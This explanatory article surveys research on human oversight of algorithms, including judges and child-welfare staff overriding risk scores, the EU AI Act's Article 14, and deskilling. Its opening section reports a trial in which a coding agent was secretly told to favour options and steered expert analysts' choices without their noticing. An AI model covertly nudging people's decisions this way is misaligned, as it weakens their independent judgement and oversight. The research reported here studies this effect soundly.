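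For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had instructions, hidden from the participants, to make an honest case for that option without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to KIberblick, none of the participants guessed this.

On the four analytical choices, the experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. They therefore chose a given option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and about 14% of the time when the agent favoured the alternative, so the coin flip changed the rate by 72 percentage points.

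Many participants probably hadn't formed an opinion before they accepted the agent's advice. In 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before they had taken a position, and in 39% they neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. But when participants had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% switched, 53 percentage points more than when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. Its preference shifted the recommendation by 17 points, which could be due to chance (p = 0.069). But the recommendation depended heavily on the earlier choices, because they helped determine whether the estimated gain met the board's threshold. In an exploratory analysis, the agent's four assigned preferences correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An expert can therefore make the last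 decision independently and still reach a conclusion that the agent's earlier preferences largely determined.

When participants explained their choices, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. According to KIberblick's headline, the experts followed the agent without noticing, but the evidence that they didn't notice is weaker than the evidence that they followed it. They remembered most of their decisions accurately. A person asked to justify a statistical method will normally give the argument for it rather than name whoever suggested it, and the agent's arguments were honest. Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether the participants were persuaded or simply went along.

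The agent in the trial was also instructed to favour one option, which made it more one-sided than an ordinary assistant might be. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had no more than two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limitations are unlikely to account for an effect of 72 points, but an agricultural economist with firm views on measuring productivity might have resisted the agent's advice more.

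凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, says that research experience, education and self-rated expertise did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. Experience did help in the mammography experiment, probably because an experienced radiologist can see when a suggested rating doesn't fit the image, whereas in the farming task both options were defensible and there was no error to notice.

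### The benefits of using the agent

Analysts who used the agent did better in other ways. 凤凰网 reports that 6% of their analyses had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 55% of those done without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. However, the coin flips decided only which options the agent favoured, not who used it, so the two groups may have differed in skill or motivation. The evidence that the agent improved the work is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it influenced the analysts.

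A smaller study gives reason for caution about the lower rate of flaws. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals with varying knowledge of data science used the same agent on a company's hiring test. Participants who delegated more work to it finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, so they finished less. Participants chose how much to delegate, so the study doesn't prove that delegation caused the invalid solutions.

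Both sets of results may be right. An agent could prevent coding mistakes that people make when working alone, while people who delegate too much to it miss the agent's own mistakes.

### When deference is reasonable

When an expert and an AI disagree, and the expert has no further information about which is right, the expert does better to follow whichever is more accurate on similar cases. An expert who follows a more accurate AI will sometimes accept wrong advice, but would be wrong more often by overruling it.

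The radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment had some reason to trust the suggestions. Suppose a radiologist who would be right 75% of the time alone recognised that the first ten suggestions were all correct. Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a rate from a short record by adding one success and one failure, would put the tool's accuracy at 11/12, or about 92%. Following the tool was therefore reasonable at first. But the suggestions were right on only 70% of the next 40 mammograms, so the radiologist would have done better alone. Continuing to trust the tool because of its early record was a mistake, but it would have been hard to avoid without feedback.

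Deference can also be the best policy for a whole task. Vaccaro and colleagues' results and an essay in the medical journal JAMA, described by Medical Economics, both suggest that an AI works best alone when it is consistently better than people. But someone whose job is to check the AI can't do that job by deferring to it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality warns that keeping a human in the loop assumes people will review AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do.

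When a question has no right answer, an analyst can't over-rely on an agent in the usual sense, because there is no wrong output to accept. An analyst loses little by following an agent's preference between two equivalent ways to lay out a chart. But the choice between yield per hectare and yield per unit of cost depends on whether the cooperative is short of land or money. The agent can explain the options, but the members should decide which matters more to them. If there is time, the analyst can run both versions and report whether the recommendation changes. Before signing an analysis, Turner wants to be able to explain how its conclusions might change under the alternatives.

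### Many experts, one model

Deference that is reasonable for one expert can be harmful when many experts use the same model. Suppose five doctors are each wrong on 20% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. A majority vote would be wrong only about 6% of the time, because at least three doctors would have to make a mistake on the same case. If all five copy a model that is wrong on 20% of cases, the vote is wrong 20% of the time. The doctors also all agree, so a patient who asks for a second opinion gets false reassurance.

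Correlated choices cause a similar problem where there is no right answer. Herdagdelen and colleagues' trial used separate coin flips to give participants agents with different preferences. Outside the trial, coworkers may well use the same model, with the same preferences. KIberblick reports that when the agent had no assigned preference, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs.

When ten analysts choose independently and at random between two equally defensible options, at least nine of them agree only about 2% of the time. If they all use a model that recommends the same option, and each follows the recommendation 86% of the time, at least nine choose that option about 58% of the time. A reader of their ten reports would then see a near-consensus, although the evidence favours neither option.

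The loss of independent judgement can be put as a number. If *n* analysts' choices have a correlation of *r* with one another, together they carry as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent analysts. Two analysts who each follow a shared model 86% of the time agree in about 76% of cases instead of 50%, which gives a correlation of 0.52 if the model is equally likely to favour either option. Ten such analysts are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.52), or about 1.8 independent ones.

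According to 凤凰网, the researchers warn that shared preferences could create a false consensus and make AI safety reviews less independent. For example, if a laboratory's safety team and its outside reviewers analyse a model with the same agent, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Agents may also be less biased than people by views about the topic they are studying. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) compared two coding agents with human research teams that had studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. Telling the agents to hold an anti-immigration view had no detectable effect on their estimates, whereas researchers' own beliefs about immigration had been a major source of differences between the human teams. An agent that many researchers share might therefore remove some human bias while spreading its own preferences. But the study doesn't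 show whether researchers who work with such an agent would keep their own beliefs out of the analysis.

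## What happens when officials overrule an algorithm, and what the law requires of them

Judges and child welfare staff in many places work with a risk score, which estimates from a person's records how likely a bad outcome is. They can usually override the score, or decide against its recommendation, and they often do. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on such scores in criminal courts. It finds that overrides are frequent, that the scores affect decisions modestly at most, and that there is little evidence about when overriding helps. Most of the scores come from simple statistical formulas, not modern machine learning.

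### What an official needs to know

An override is good when the official knows something relevant that the algorithm lacks. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put this in symbols. Let X be the recorded facts, such as age and past charges, U the relevant facts that the algorithm doesn't have, and ε noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner. The two predictions are then

algorithm: f(X)  judge: g(X, U, ε).

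A judge has information that the algorithm lacks (U), but can also be swayed by irrelevant factors (ε) and can misjudge the information that both have (X). Overriding the algorithm helps if the value of the judge's extra information outweighs these errors.

Staff at a child protection service in Colorado have useful information that its algorithm lacks. The algorithm's score, described in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), runs from 1 to 20 and predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. It is based mainly on the family's past contact with the service and does not include the new allegation. A child with no history may therefore get a low score even if the caller makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, which state law requires the service to investigate. A family with a long history may get a high score even if the call describes nothing that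 legally counts as abuse. Staff who have heard the call can correct both mistakes even if they are no better than the algorithm at predicting risk in general.

Risk scores also leave courts plenty of room to do better, but a score's weakness doesn't make a judge's own prediction more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. The tools ranked a person who went on to misbehave as riskier than one who didn't about 64% to 73% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

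### Why overrides are hard to score

A judge who keeps a defendant in jail can't find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, whereas a radiologist who overrules a scan-reading tool may later learn which reading was correct. Statisticians use the term *selective labels problem* for cases like the judge's, where the decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

Suppose an algorithm recommends releasing 100 defendants, and the judge releases 80 and detains 20. Court records don't show how many of those 20 would have committed crimes if released. If 10 would have, the judge identified a dangerous group, but if only one would have, the judge detained 19 people needlessly.

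Because no one can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, analyzed a large American city by assuming first that all of them would have behaved well and then that none would have. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm ranged from 0% to 98%, depending on the assumption.

Researchers can get a single answer by assuming that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, those the judge released and those the judge detained were equally risky. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) uses a similar assumption for its exact results, and gives only a range when the judge may know things that are not in the data. The assumption is a problem for evaluating overrides because it rules out the private knowledge that would make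 them worthwhile.

Randomising whether the judge sees the score solves part of the problem. For example, a court that hears 2,000 cases could show the judge the score in a random half of them.

| Outcome | Score hidden (1,000 cases) | Score shown (1,000 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Released and committed a crime | 140 | 125 |
| Released and did not | 560 | 555 |
| Detained | 300 | 320 |

Showing the score prevented 15 mistaken releases. Nobody knows how many of the detained people would have behaved, but random assignment makes the total number of people who would behave if released the same in both groups, apart from chance. If the judge released five fewer of them when the score was visible, the judge must have detained five more of them. The change in the number of errors is therefore

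(125 − 140) − (555 − 560) = −10.

The court can tell that showing the score reduced the judge's errors by ten, but not how many errors the judge made in either group. The calculation requires that the score affect defendants only through the judge's decision, so it could be wrong if the judge tells defendants their scores. It also requires that seeing the score in one case not change how the judge decides the next.

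Random assignment measures the effect of showing judges the score across many cases, but it can't establish whether a particular override was right. It also can't give the exact accuracy of the score alone, because the judge makes the decision whether or not the score is shown.

### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran a trial of this kind. Soon after an arrest, a court official decides whether the person can go free on a signature bond, a promise that requires no deposit, or must pay cash bail. The county tested the Public Safety Assessment, a formula that uses age and nine facts about criminal history to estimate the risk that the person will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A set of rules then turns these estimates into a recommendation. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed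 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

A preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts.

| | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Score and judge both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Score and judge both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Score recommended cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Score recommended a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
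| Share of cases in which they disagreed | 30.1% | 24.5% |

The judge overrode the score's recommendation in 24.5% of the cases where it was shown. When it was hidden, the judge unknowingly departed from it in about 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation therefore led the judge to agree with it in about one more case in every eighteen. Of the 232 overrides, 162 were more lenient than the score recommended.

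Seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted a decision as wrong if the judge set cash bail for someone who would not have committed a new crime on a signature bond, or gave a signature bond to someone who then committed one. The overall error rate hardly changed with the score. The results were similar when they analyzed cases in which the score recommended cash bail separately from those in which it did not, so the judge did not reliably override the recommendations that were wrong.

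Following the score automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. This conclusion is fairly safe despite the missing outcomes. In the cases where the score was hidden, following it would have meant requiring bail from 195 people whom the judge released without bail, and not requiring it from 89 people from whom the judge did. Even if none of those 89 would have committed a crime, which is the best case for the score, following it would have led to more unnecessary bail unless at least 106 of the 195, or 54%, went on to commit a crime, and only about a quarter of all the people in the data did.

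The score might have prevented some mistaken releases in exchange, so the comparison depends on how bad each error is. The judge was clearly better if an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that leads to a crime. At the lower values the researchers tried, neither was clearly better. They also had Llama 3, a general-purpose language model, decide the same cases from the same inputs, and it too set unnecessary bail more often than the judge.

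These results come from one county and about 40% of the trial's cases. Ben-Michael and colleagues describe them as an illustration of their method, not the trial's final analysis. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* and reach a similar conclusion about showing the score. Among people with the second-highest score for new crime, 45% received a signature bond when officials saw the score and 58% when they did not. Yet 28% of all defendants committed a new crime when officials saw the score and 27% when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

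Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, the score was poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at similar rates. Second, bail seems to have changed few people's behaviour. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of those arrested would misbehave under one bail decision but not another.

If that estimate is right, it also weakens the interim comparison between the judge and the score. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as correct when the person would have committed a crime without it, even if the person would also have committed one with it. A judge's decisions could therefore all count as correct even if setting bail prevented almost no crime. They acknowledge that whether a decision is correct might depend on what would happen both with and without bail.

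### Judges who did worse than the algorithm

Angelova and colleagues took a much less favourable view of judges. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city where judges had worked with a risk score for years. A judge may override a score because they disagree about who is risky, or because they want to release more or fewer people. To separate skill from leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved if it had released the same share of defendants.

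The researchers needed to know how often defendants the judge detained would have misbehaved if released, as the algorithm recommended. The city assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. If a strict judge releases 60% of low-scoring defendants and a lenient one releases 95%, the lenient judge's cases show roughly how the whole group would behave. The researchers extended the trend across judges to estimate what would happen if everyone were released.

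On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it and 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release.

The good judges were no more experienced than the others, and overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they put more weight on mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events. After hearing a case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime, they became more likely to detain other people whose records suggested little risk. Such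 overreactions are the noise in Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's formula. The freedom to override the algorithm made them possible, but it also let the good judges use what they knew.

These results and those from Dane County can both be right, because the two studies compared judges with algorithms in different ways. Ben-Michael and colleagues used the score's recommendations unchanged. In cases where the judge could not see the score, it recommended bail 36% of the time and the judge set bail 25% of the time, so the score was bound to look harsh. A county could fix that by raising the threshold for bail. Angelova and colleagues compared the judge and the algorithm at the same release rate, which removed this difference. The Dane County score might have done better in such a comparison, but it was only weakly related to defendants' actual behaviour, so there is little reason to expect that. The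 two places also used different scores.

A court that wanted to act on Angelova and colleagues' findings would have to restrict most judges' power to override the algorithm while leaving it with a few. Identifying those few requires many cases per judge and a good way to estimate the missing outcomes. The court could instead teach the other judges what the better ones pay attention to, which might be easier, but nobody has shown that such training works.

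### Child welfare staff who caught faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to test whether officials notice bad advice. Staff on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 and needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss cases the system marked as highest risk. The system calculated some inputs wrongly, often by recording a zero when a family had a history, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores staff saw with the ones they should have seen.

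Staff used the tool but did not follow it blindly. After it was introduced, they investigated more of the highest-risk cases and fewer of the low-risk ones, while the share of all cases they investigated stayed at about 45%. When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases in which it was too low and about 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have carried the highest-risk mark at about the same rate regardless of the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

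They were less successful with scores that were too high, and mostly corrected these only at the top of the scale. They investigated 66% of all the cases the system marked as highest risk, and 57% of those it marked by mistake. They therefore overruled mistaken marks more often than marks overall, even though doing so required a supervisor's approval.

Caseworkers' later decisions support the staff's judgement. Among the investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, caseworkers offered services to more than half of the families whose score had been too low, and to 15% of the others. As with bail, nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the cases that staff dismissed.

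De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff did well because they could still see the county's records, had heard the call, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A new employee who has always had a score to look at might not notice when it is wrong. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have helped staff find the fault, or it might have persuaded them to trust the faulty scores.

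The study measures something narrower than the bail studies do. Its standard is the score the tool should have displayed, so it shows that staff could work around faulty inputs, not that they could outperform a tool that was working properly.

The Colorado trial offers better evidence on a working tool. Grimon and Mills randomly assigned 4,681 children to have the score available or hidden when teams of staff discussed whether to investigate. They then measured outcomes using hospital records, which avoids much of the selective labels problem because the records cover children whether or not the service investigated the family.

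Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21% among the children whose scores were available. A broader index of harm fell by 0.05 standard deviations, a small change that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046). Teams did not investigate more families overall, or more of those with high scores. Notes from their discussions suggest that teams with the score did not have to search through a family's history and could focus more on what had changed at home.

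Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the score also did better than the score alone would have, which would make this a case of complementarity. This estimate rests on modelling, because the algorithm did not decide alone for any group of children. Two features of the Colorado process may help explain the contrast with Dane County. The teams had the new allegation, which the score ignored, and several people had to agree on each decision.

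However, people do not always intervene when they are most needed. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

### How labels and blame affect overrides

Officials may also override an algorithm for reasons unrelated to what they know about the case. Sofoklis Goulas, Rigissa Megalokonomou and Panagiotis Sotirakopoulos tested one such reason in a randomised experiment published in PNAS Nexus in 2026. Education experts reviewed proposed grades for the same student work, and the researchers told some that an AI had proposed the grades and others that a person had (Parker 2026, *Humans Monitoring AI*).

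When a proposed grade was harsher than the one an expert would have given, experts tended to raise it more if they thought it came from an AI. Parker, a journalist, puts the difference at 22%. The explanation offered is that people respect a colleague's harshness more than a machine's.

This kind of experiment can test Zwaan and colleagues' argument that bad information misleads people whatever its source. The label made experts defer less to the AI, which is the reverse of automation bias. Grading differs from diagnosis, though, and an expert who has read an essay already has a view of what grade it deserves.

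The extra correction prompted by the AI label made the result fairer if the proposed grade was too harsh, but worse if the grade was already right. A school that uses AI to propose grades in some classes and teachers in others could also give identical essays different final grades, even if the same expert reviews them all.

Fear of blame can also lead officials to follow an algorithm's recommendation. The economist Albright studied bail cases in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. Recommendations to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright's explanation is that judges suffer less for a mistake when they have followed a recommendation. If someone they release commits a crime, they can point to the advice, whereas a judge who released the person against advice takes the blame alone.

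Public scrutiny can have a similar effect. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards, and defendants' rates of misconduct hardly changed. The election seems to have changed what judges were willing to be blamed for, but it doesn't seem to have made them better at choosing when to override.

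### What Article 14 requires

European law relies heavily on people's power to override AI systems. The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes some uses of AI as high-risk, including marking exams, screening job applicants, deciding who can receive public benefits and helping police assess the risk that someone will reoffend. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. This oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

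The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
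- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. Those areas include many of the cases in which a false match would do the most harm.

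Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. A benefits office, for example, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act therefore places few direct duties on the official. It requires the provider to make an override possible and the office to appoint someone able to carry it out, but it doesn't specify when that person should override.

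Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, or a limit on how many correct outputs they may wrongly override. An office could appoint trained people with full authority whose overrides were no better than those of most judges in Angelova and colleagues' study. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether such oversight counts as effective under Article 14. The duty concerning automation bias is also modest, since it only requires keeping people aware of the problem. Even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi and colleagues' trial did worse with flawed advice than with sound advice.

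None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Under guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement doesn't exempt a decision from this rule, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A bank therefore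 can't avoid Article 22 just by having an employee pass on the result.

### Green's and Elish's criticisms

Ben Green, who studies government use of algorithms, thinks rules requiring human oversight can do more harm than good. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and argued that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies give governments a reason to adopt flawed tools, since an agency can answer any criticism of a tool by saying that a person makes the final decision.

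Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that a judge had used COMPAS, a commercial risk score, at his sentencing, although the company kept its method secret. In 2016, the state's Supreme Court allowed the practice, provided that the score did not determine the sentence and that judges received written warnings about its limits. The judge's discretion thus helped to justify the use of a score that the defendant could not check. If judges can't tell when a score is wrong, a warning gives the defendant little protection.

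Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review and reject the plan. Dane County did something close to providing this evidence when it tested its score in a randomised trial. Few agencies run such trials, and they take time. The county began randomising cases in mid-2017, and the summary of the results appeared in January 2024.

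The evidence from child welfare shows that Green's first point does not always hold. Hotline staff in Allegheny County did correct faulty scores, and the Colorado teams seem to have improved on theirs. But legislators who require oversight everywhere without testing it are assuming that people will do what they have only sometimes been shown to do. Each agency has to measure whether review improves decisions with its own staff and tool.

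In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest to an automated system with the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. That person protects the system and its makers by taking the blame. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots had to fly by hand in conditions they had little practice with. The pilots got much of the blame, although the design of the automation had helped put them in that position.

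Albright's finding that the recommendation shielded the judge from blame is compatible with Elish, despite the apparent contradiction, if people blame an official mainly for departing from the system's advice or for failing to step in when it goes wrong. A caseworker who wrongly dismisses a high score has the warning on record against them, while one who follows it and investigates an innocent family has an excuse. Under those conditions, officials may have a right to override the system on paper but be better off never using it.

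The AI Act partly addresses Elish's concern, because its main duties and fines fall on providers and deployers rather than on the employee who misses an error. It doesn't stop an employer from disciplining that employee, or a prosecutor from bringing charges under other laws.

### Appeal, dignity and accountability

Defenders of human oversight reply that it has purposes besides accuracy, because a person who loses a benefit or stays in jail needs someone to appeal to. Where the General Data Protection Regulation allows an automated decision because of a contract or the person's consent, it gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. The AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in some high-risk decisions that seriously affect a person.

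An appeal can also make overrides more accurate. A claimant can explain that a record belongs to someone else with the same name, or that last month's income was a one-time payment. Neither the algorithm nor an official who never hears from the claimant would have these facts. Appeals provide them only when claimants know how to appeal and have the time to do it.

The argument from dignity favours human judgement whether or not it produces better results. Reuben Binns, a computer scientist, argues in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops* (2022) that individual justice means assessing each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. An algorithm trained on past cases can only generalise, so on this view only human judgement can provide individual justice. But judges generalise too. In Angelova and colleagues' study, some detained low-risk defendants because of someone else's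 violent crime.

Human oversight can also make decisions more accountable. A judge can explain in court why they set bail, and a higher court can reject those reasons. A court can't question a score that way, but it can question the agency that chose the tool, so the people who decided to use it and set its threshold share the accountability.

These replies justify giving people a human to turn to, but not having an official check every output before it takes effect. An agency could let an accurate system settle routine claims and assign its staff to appeals, where they would have time to listen and new facts to consider. For decisions such as detention, where a mistake does serious harm before any appeal can succeed, an official has to be involved from the start.

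## How supervision weakens over time and with AI agents

Someone who checks an AI system has to keep doing it well for months or years, and for most of that time nothing is wrong. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people find this so hard. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the automatic controls and take over when those failed.

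Taking over from automation is harder than running the plant by hand every day. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. This skill fades without use, so an operator who has only watched for years may handle the controls like a beginner. A plant also mostly needs manual control when something unusual has gone wrong, and the operator taking over knows little about what the process has been doing. Manual operators used to come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm may have to act at once.

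Bainbridge concluded that operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She also suspected that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned from manual control, and that later operators would lack those skills. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County who worked around faulty risk scores had likewise learned the job before the tool existed.

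Experiments showed that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Alarms can replace this monitoring, but then someone has to notice when an alarm breaks. Some plants made operators keep a written log, but this didn't solve the problem because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The half-hour limit applies best to a person on the loop, such as the duty radiologist who watches an AI system reorder the queue of scans. A radiologist who reads and signs every report is actively working all day. That work can also become habitual, but the old vigilance experiments don't show how quickly.

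Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short part of each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a growing fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. She thought only a reliable automatic response could handle failures that develop within seconds. In her view, engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

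### Measuring attention and skill

As people supervising an AI pay less attention, they catch a smaller share of its errors. A hospital could measure this by planting known errors in its scan-reading tool's output and comparing how many a radiologist corrects early and late in a shift. To detect deskilling, the hospital has to test the radiologist without the tool and compare their accuracy with what it would have been if they had never used it.

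Measuring only one of these can be misleading. A radiologist who misses a bleed while using the tool may have lost the ability to see it, or may not have looked carefully. If they find similar bleeds once the tool is off, they still have the skill.

Measuring a catch rate with planted errors is also slow. If a radiologist catches around 60% of errors, a hospital needs to plant about 90 to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. At five a month, that would take a year and a half, and the rate could change in the meantime. Most hospitals would therefore have to pool results across their staff.

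### Colonoscopists before and after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Doctors judge their own performance by their adenoma detection rate, the share of their colonoscopies that find at least one adenoma, a growth that may turn into cancer. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

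In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The fall of 6.0 percentage points has a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other differences.

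This observational study did not assign doctors or patients to periods at random, so the season, the mix of patients or some other change at the centres could explain part of the fall. Doctors who had just got the software may also have reserved it for certain patients, so the patients they examined without it may no longer have been typical.

A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The trial counted colonoscopies that found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory to examine the tissue.

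| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but neither group's unaided rate changed significantly between the start and end of the trial. The trial was large enough to show that a fall like the Polish one was unlikely among the experienced doctors. Their odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the earlier odds, with a plausible range of 0.76 to 1.12, while the adjusted figure in Poland was 0.69. The evidence about the inexperienced doctors is weaker because three of the seven did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in the last phase, and improvement with practice could have hidden a loss.

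Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain the disagreement. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The harm might therefore be temporary. Pedersen and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. A habit of searching less could carry over to the next patient examined without AI. On this explanation, the Polish doctors still had their skill but had stopped using it fully, which would have been just as bad for their patients as losing it.

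Other differences could matter as much. The experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI even when it was on, so they may never have relied on it. The trial also excluded polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed any decline in detecting them. A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, found that unaided detection did not decline after AI was introduced, but the study lasted three years, long enough for ordinary learning to offset a loss of skill.

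The Polish result is worrying enough that a hospital where doctors use AI for only some patients should keep checking how well those doctors perform without it, although the result does not show that AI makes experienced doctors permanently worse.

### Why one-off experiments miss these effects

Most experiments on AI advice are too short to detect any of this. The trial of analysts who worked with a coding agent, for example, gave each person one task. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist people. Only 51 (about 19%) addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes with repeated use.

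They define four effects. To illustrate them, suppose a hospital could measure the accuracy of four comparable groups of radiologists in the same week.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Has never had the tool | 80% |
| Is using the tool for the first time | 86% |
| Is using the tool after a year with it | 83% |
| Has just lost the tool after a year with it | 75% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain on first use, 86 − 80 = 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from getting used to the tool, 83 − 86 = −3 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, 83 − 80 = 3 points, which is the hospital's gain from having the tool permanently. The *skilling effect* compares radiologists who have just lost the tool with those who never had it, 75 − 80 = −5 points, and is called deskilling when it is negative.

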